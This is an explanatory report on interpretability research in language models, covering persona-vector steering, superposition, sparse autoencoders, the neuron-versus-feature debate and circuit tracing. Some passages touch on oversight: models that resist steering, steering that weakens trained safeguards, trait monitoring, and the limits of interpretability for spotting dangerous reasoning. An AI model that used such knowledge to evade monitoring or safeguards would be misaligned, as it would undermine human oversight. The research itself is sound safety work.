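Researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues used steering to study a model's character. From a plain-language description of a trait, their automated pipeline produces responses that show the trait and responses that don't. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two groups. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations suppresses the trait. This could be useful after fine-tuning, which can change a model's personality in ways the developer did not intend. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait without changing the activations.

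Later work often uses the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One team used the same pipeline to extract ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, and found that they could combine traits by adding and subtracting vectors. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write descriptions of 406 fictional characters together with their trait scores, and looked for directions that matched the scores. Since the model supplied both the characters and the scores, such a direction would reflect the model's concept of a trait, which may differ from what a psychologist would measure.

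*Persona Cartography* puts the traits into the weights, somewhat as LoRRA does for honesty, but its low-rank adapters come from character training rather than from a target in activation space. In models with 4 to 32 billion weights, researchers could scale these adapters to strengthen a trait, invert them to suppress it, and add them together to combine traits. The project also searches for traits that nobody defined in advance, because a language model may have personas that human questionnaires would miss.

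### Unreliable effects

A vector that works still has to be applied at the right strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts each, in three models with about 2 to 3 billion weights. As the strength increased, fewer responses were understeered and more were oversteered, so the success rate rose and then fell. The useful range of strengths varied substantially with the concept and the method, and somewhat less with the prompt. For one method, the range was more than 20 times lower on one model than on the other two. Surface features such as emoji use and punctuation style were the hardest to steer, even though they are easy to request in a prompt.

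A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs, and an average will hide this. Suppose adding a vector raises the probability of an honest answer by 0.3 on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other 30%. The average effect is still an increase of 0.15. Sometimes even the average effect is the opposite of the intended one, as it was to a small degree for Ying and colleagues' general truth direction.

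Evidence on how model size affects steering is mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 in a model with 160 million weights to 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion, while the average effect roughly tripled. The count is based on a linear score that predicts steering success, not on measured success. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found no detectable trend among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion weights. Steering still had a significant effect on held-out data in five models from several families, with 24 to 72 billion weights, so it can still work in larger models. The *Science* study's observation may be correct for the models it covers, but the study doesn't separate model size from age, and these other results don't support a general rule.

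Large models may also counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards "body positions" while it answered a maths question, and report that it sometimes corrected itself. They link the corrections to internal features that detect off-topic text, though they could examine only one layer with a sparse autoencoder and did not test steering towards harmful content. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, warns developers against depending on steering in their safety plans, because a model from December 2024 can already resist it. The warning is reasonable, but the forecast in the title needs evidence from larger models, which the post calls for.

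Even when steering succeeds, it can unintentionally change other behaviours. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, measuring both the target behaviour and other safety-relevant ones. Success and side effects both depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and poor combinations had severe side effects. Steering can also weaken the safeguards that developers train into a model.

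Steering often makes text less fluent too. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Autosteer, a steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on two Llama models with 10 goals and 30 prompts per goal. A language model graded the outputs. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on the grading scale and still produced less of the intended behaviour than a plain instruction did. AxBench, a larger benchmark, also found prompting more effective than steering.

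### What a successful push shows

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed". Successful steering shows that changing the activations can produce the behaviour, but not that the model uses the same direction when nobody intervenes.

Suppose the later layers read only the second entry of an activation, and a researcher finds the direction $v$ = (1, 0.1). In ordinary texts, the activation moves along $v$ by about one unit, which changes the second entry by 0.1, too little to affect an answer. When the researcher adds $20v$, the second entry changes by 2 and the answer flips. The push works only through the small part of $v$ that the later layers read, and only because it is twenty times the normal size.

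Adding a vector can also change the output while bypassing most of the model's computation. Near the final layer, a vector that resembles the network's output vector for "happy" will make that word more likely, whether or not the model had represented any mood. A vector may also capture an unintended difference between the training prompts. The vector for fear of marriage comes from prompts that tell the model to personify someone with that fear, so adding it may reproduce the effect of the instruction to play a role, much as some lie detectors turned out to detect the instruction to lie.

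I don't think this matters for control. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model can check whether a vector reduces sycophancy without causing damage elsewhere, and doesn't need to know how the unsteered model produces it. But showing that the vector works doesn't explain why the model is sycophantic.

Other replies try to answer the objection with better experiments. Researchers can keep the push within the range that ordinary texts produce and compare it with pushes of the same size in random directions. They can also remove the direction and see whether ordinary behaviour changes. The "love" and "hate" direction failed this test in Zou and colleagues' utility experiment.

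The 2026 work on predicting steering success provides more indirect evidence. Across about 23 families of concepts, its linear score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the size of the steering effect, which would be surprising if steering worked mainly by accident. Some of the correlation is trivial, since concepts with a score near zero also have effects near zero. Without those concepts, the correlation remained strong in the 7B and 8B models (0.83 to 0.93) but weakened in the smaller ones, where few concepts were left to compare.

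Researchers can also look for the parts of the network that write the direction. *Steering at the Source* (2026) traces personas to a few attention heads in a single layer (three heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and proposes steering there, because steering the whole residual stream may amplify unrelated noise. If those heads write the persona direction during ordinary runs, and blocking them removes the persona, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the direction. Testing this involves tracing a mechanism through individual components, as in circuits research.

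## Breaking activations into features

With probes and steering vectors, researchers can only find concepts they have thought to look for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead break the activations into parts before naming any of them. The obvious parts are the neurons of the MLP layers, since each has its own activation and weights. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and for years most of the field attributed this to superposition.

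### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to keep track of three features but has only two activation entries. It can represent them as three directions, each 120 degrees from the others:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero.

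| Active features (strength 1) | Activation | Dot products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. If two are active, they interfere, and the network reads each at half its strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. If each occurs independently in half of all texts, that share rises to 57%.

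The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned triangles like this one, along with pairs, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The change from storing features separately to storing them in superposition was abrupt.

Steering can cause the same interference. If feature 2 is active at strength 0.5 and a researcher adds $d_1$, the reading for feature 2 falls to zero.

The first activation entry in this example responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. But as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) would each affect both entries without interfering, because their directions are perpendicular. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem.

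### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with two steps. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $f$ says how strongly that direction is present. Researchers train the SAE on a huge number of activations from one place in the model, to minimise

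$$L = \| h - \hat{h} \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when entries of $f$ are active. The columns of $W_d$ must keep a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $f$ and enlarging the columns, without making $f$ sparser. Training uses no predefined concepts or labels.

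In the triangle example, an SAE with decoder columns $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ can reconstruct the activation (1, 0) exactly in many ways, because the three directions add up to zero. Two of these are $f$ = (1, 0, 0) and $f$ = (2, 1, 1). With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the first has a penalty of 0.1 and the second 0.4, so training favours the first, which is also the right answer.

However, the SAE can do slightly better with $f$ = (0.95, 0, 0), which gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total of 0.0975. The penalty therefore makes the SAE understate the feature a little. Later designs try to reduce this shrinkage, for example by limiting the number of active entries directly.

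Dictionaries for real models are far larger. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained one with about 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. The method also works on older image models. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the early layers of the image classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied. The SAEs revealed additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the family that was visible in single neurons, and they split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. (A related network, the transcoder, imitates an MLP layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations.)

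### How researchers label a feature

A trained SAE produces millions of unnamed directions. To name one, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a short description. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an automated version of this method for neurons in 2023, and others later used the same idea for SAE features. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation's score measured how well those predictions matched the real activations.

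Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, but human explanations were still better.

Labels are often wrong because the strongest examples aren't typical. A feature labelled "God" because the twenty passages that activate it most are about God may also be active, more weakly, on thousands of other passages. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how features with such labels turned out to respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no logical connection. A feature can also be inactive when the concept in its label is present, which nobody will notice by reading only the texts on which it is active.

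A label can also correctly describe the inputs that activate a unit but omit the unit's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

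In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found what became the best-known feature, an entry in their Claude dictionary that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially increased its activity, the model brought the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant, and it stopped when they reversed the change, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*. This was steering with a direction that nobody had specified in advance, and it is good evidence that the direction has something to do with the bridge. The result has the same limits as other steering results, and it doesn't show whether the model has other features for the bridge.

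### Whether the dictionary matches the model

A dictionary of features can be useful even if it doesn't list the units the model computes with. The stronger claim is that it does list them, which would make a large enough dictionary a complete description of the model. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces this view to the assumptions that the model represents everything it uses as a direction and that each such direction stands for one interpretable thing.

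The first problem is that the dictionaries leave out part of the activations. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they ran the model on the rebuilt activations, its predictions were about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, which suggests that the missing part wasn't just noise. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists high reconstruction error among the main limitations of these methods. Chris Olah has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

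A second problem is that features split as the dictionary grows. In the triangle example, suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together, which gives the activation (0.5, 0.87). With three entries, an exact reconstruction needs $f$ = (1, 1, 0), with a penalty of 0.2. A bigger SAE can add a fourth direction that points straight at (0.5, 0.87), so it needs only one active entry and the penalty drops to 0.1. The fourth entry lowers the loss even if the model only ever computes features 1 and 2. In the same way, "red" and "car" can become a single "red car" feature.

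Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a second SAE on the directions learned by a first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is hard to say which of these levels the model itself uses.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs differing only in these weights could learn largely different dictionaries. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 entries each shared only around 30% of their features. Each SAE may be finding a different sample of a much larger set of real features, in which case neither dictionary is close to complete.

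Other researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The usual summary scores often didn't show whether an SAE had captured learned computation, so a high average interpretability score is weak evidence about the model. One explanation the researchers offer is that text already has the kind of sparse structure that SAEs are trained to extract, and a random network largely preserves it. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learning, so this result doesn't make the Golden Gate Bridge feature an illusion.

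### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported how well SAEs performed on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. If SAE features were the model's real concepts, a detector built from a few of them should work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than an ordinary linear probe, which can rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

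Instead, the linear probes were close to perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE feature didn't fit even the training data well, and detectors that combined several features fitted it but then did worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered for the task.

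The team decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority. Besides this result, they cited concepts missing from dictionaries and features that looked interpretable but often failed to activate when they should. They planned to keep SAEs as one tool among several, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Astral Codex Ten describes a wider loss of enthusiasm in 2024 and 2025, as SAEs generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated verses about the field, adds the complaint that training SAEs is more art than science.

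Later in 2025, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues responded to results of this kind by arguing that SAEs are a poor choice for acting on known concepts but a good one for discovering unknown ones. This seems right, but it only partly answers the result. Harmful intent is a known concept with plenty of labels, which is where a supervised probe is strongest, so the test is little evidence about how well SAEs discover new concepts. It does count against the stronger claim that an SAE's dictionary lists the model's concepts, because a handful of entries in such a dictionary should have been enough to detect one of the more important ones.

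In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) still start from superposition and use sparse coding to separate the features, but add tests based on behavioural tasks to check whether the results match human concepts.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He thinks researchers, including himself, misread the standard examples of superposition, and that most neurons have one main function that people can recognise with better tools. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

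Cammarata's first evidence comes from the image model. He now thinks the famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. This description also predicts how the neuron responds to other images. The Hindustan Times reports that it responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell. Cammarata also returns to the circuit in which he and Olah had seen a car feature spread across unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. He now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

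He then trained improved versions of InceptionV1. The original has almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In versions with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, he rates 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons as easily interpretable. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several, but they didn't mix unrelated things. This is strong evidence that the mixing in the original's late layers was avoidable, but it doesn't explain Gorton's results, which come from the early layers.

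Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who sees only the trained neuron may think the patterns are unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another case, in which a neuron was active on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr".

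For language models he relies on audits with AI tools, and the headline numbers are a long way from those of 2023.

| Model and date | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose short GPT-4 explanation captured over half the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 (preliminary) | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

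In the Qwen3 audit, about 7% of poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

The rows measure different things, so 1.7% and 90% don't show a fifty-fold improvement, as thezvi warns. The 2023 figure is based on whether an explanation could predict a neuron's activations, while the new ones rest on a judgement about whether those activations belong together. A pole is one side of a neuron, positive or negative, so a Qwen3 neuron with one role on each side can count as clean twice. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is fairer, and sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but it still uses two different tests.

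Cammarata acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the activation threshold. A lower threshold includes more loosely related material. For example, a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. He advises against treating any single cleanliness score as precise.

### Objections and later tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His worry is reasonable because people are good at finding a theme in almost any list. A theme is stronger evidence that a neuron has a single meaning if it predicts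 how the neuron responds to new inputs, as it did for the V shapes.

His other objection is that even if researchers understand part of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the Hindustan Times's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to inspect. Cammarata hopes that as researchers explain more of a network, the explanations will constrain one another like the answers in a crossword, so that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one part. He calls this hope highly speculative.

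Even if every neuron were readable, the residual stream would still have superposition. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write into a vector with 1,600 entries, which can hold at most 1,600 perpendicular directions. Unless nearly all of the neurons duplicate one another, their outputs must overlap. The probes and steering vectors of representation engineering mostly operate on that vector, so interference would still affect them.

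Some evidence for using neurons as units predates the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Sparsity was one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs, and neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model.

In Goodfire's November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them and that their activity is predictable. Their tests included simulating a neuron's activations from its description and writing new inputs to activate it, which comes closer to the 2023 standard than judging themes does. In a model that uses only some of its MLP parts for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.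 This makes it easier to justify focusing on strong activations, at least for average behaviour. Cammarata is a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication.

Researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in a forum reply (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). An average over ordinary text is poor evidence of how a model will behave in those situations, because a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on activations that hardly affect the average.

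Shone and Dunlap, from Anthropic's fellows programme, came closest to an outside test in work published later in November. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron is active on unrelated inputs, but it makes the same contribution each time. These results support Cammarata's conclusion that neurons are readable, but Shone and Dunlap used a different criterion and didn't check his percentages.

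Researchers also switched neurons off to see which ones a model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got the fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to it. Even with a good label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

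## Case studies of traced circuits

Working out how neurons, features or attention heads combine into a circuit is slow, so researchers usually do it for one narrow task or even a single prompt.

### Activation patching

The basic tool is activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. A "clean" prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In the "corrupted" version Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. If the output moves towards "Mary", that activation carries information the answer depends on. Bau and his colleagues used a version of this method, causal tracing, on the Michael Jordan prompt.

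A convenient score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The recovered share is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the score is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Copying the output of attention head A raises the score from −4 to 2, so the recovery is 6/8, or 75%. Copying head B's output raises it only to −3.6, a recovery of 5%.

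This tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer while the rest of the network runs as usual. To test whether the part is necessary, the researcher copies the corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose that doing this to head A lowers the score only from 4 to 3.6. Head A can supply the answer, but the model hardly depends on it, perhaps because another head does the same job. Corrupting parts one at a time therefore misses those that have a substitute. If the answer instead requires two heads together, corrupting either one ruins it, but restoring only one achieves nothing, so restoring parts one at a time misses both heads.

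### Indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The task is called indirect object identification, because the right answer is the person who receives the drink. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

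The researchers started at the output and worked backwards using path patching. Ordinary patching affects everything after the patched head, but path patching passes the changed value only along a chosen route, such as straight to the output. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

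Three heads in late layers pushed directly and strongly towards the right name. They paid most of their attention to "Mary", and they seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For these three heads, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for what made these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John", and worked back towards the input in the same way. The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups.

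| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce a similar signal using the information from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
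| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues removed all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over.

To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average value, which removes information about the particular names. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference, so it is nearly sufficient for the task, at least with the MLPs left intact.

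A harder test is completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both equally. This held when the researchers removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the sets of heads that would make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score. The circuit is incomplete by their own standard. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did just as badly in this search. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLPs after the first layer contribute, although removing them all made the model unable to do the task.

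The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. Since the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, it should struggle if both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John, the wrong name, did not cause this problem. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

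Later researchers have treated the circuit as a reference point, despite its gaps. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task to study the model's failures and reports an accuracy of about 80%, well below 99.3%, so the success rate seems to depend on the choice of prompts or scoring. The circuit may also no longer be a fair test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because it is so well known that they may remember it instead of finding it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main groups of heads and credits the discovery to Anthropic, though Wang and most of his co-authors were at Redwood Research.

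### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way of tracing features instead of whole attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $a_k$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

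$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{k \to \ell}\, a_k.$$

A cross-layer transcoder is trained like a sparse autoencoder, except that its target is the real MLP output. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature can write to many layers, which shortens the chains researchers have to follow. On one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. The shorter chains may, however, skip steps that the model takes.

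Swapping the transcoder in for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for every prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention patterns to those from the original run. The corrected version is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

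With attention fixed, features influence one another by simple addition. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of the routes between them. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.8 from an error node. The total is 4, so Texas accounts for half of the input and a fifth has no explanation.

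An attribution graph contains all such contributions for one output token. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune those with little influence on the output. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, while the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. A person then groups nodes with related meanings into "supernodes" and draws a simpler diagram.

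The diagram is still a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify a group of features in that model and check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. They rely most on changes in the output, because their technique forces some of the changes inside the model to agree with the graph. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first from the model. Predictions were fairly good one layer after an intervention but became much worse over many layers.

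### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contains both a two-step route and direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Together, these two groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of the answer.

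Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

These results fit the graph, but any large disturbance might change an answer, so a swap is more convincing. The researchers traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". General disruption would be unlikely to produce California's capital, so the model must be able to use a representation of the state to find the capital. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, although some required a stronger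 intervention. The experiment doesn't measure how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer.

### Planning a rhyme

A model writing a poem could improvise each line and look for a rhyme at the last word, or it could pick the last word in advance and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise. They asked it for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

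"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines a rhyming couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" in the first. It traces "rabbit" back to features active at the line break, before the second line began. The sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then affected how the line ended several words later.

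When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the next line with "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

This shows that the model can represent a planned word in advance, but not that the plan affects the words leading up to it. So the researchers made another graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features were active there too, and they promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line so that it led up to "habit". When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time, and the model often rewrote the rest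 of the line to fit. For example, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

Features for planned words appeared in only about half the poems examined. The transcoder may have no features for some words, or the model may not always plan.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these they think they have described only a small fraction of the mechanism.

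The biggest omission is why an attention head attends where it does. A graph records only what information the head moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this only to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out that the head attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. They also tried a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The Rooney question from the start of this report would probably be just as hard to explain, since attention to the earlier A's likely caused the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues' circuit has roughly the opposite gap, since it explains much of the attention but none of the MLPs.

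Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give an answer because something has switched a feature off.

Tracing a circuit is laborious. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, with additional time needed for interventions. Training the transcoder beforehand can take days on an expensive processor, even for a modestly sized model.

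### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains one token in one response. It can provide a counterexample to a general claim, such as that language models never look ahead, but it can't show how often a model plans or reasons in two steps. The model may also be doing something unusually simple on the quarter of prompts that produce readable graphs. For the same reason, a search that finds no dangerous reasoning is weak evidence that there is none, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on such a result.

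To find out how general a mechanism is, researchers have to look for it in many prompts and in other models. This has become easier since 2025, when Anthropic released open-source tracing tools and used them to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia also hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to a 4-billion-parameter model that also takes images, but human experts still derive the final circuit by hand.

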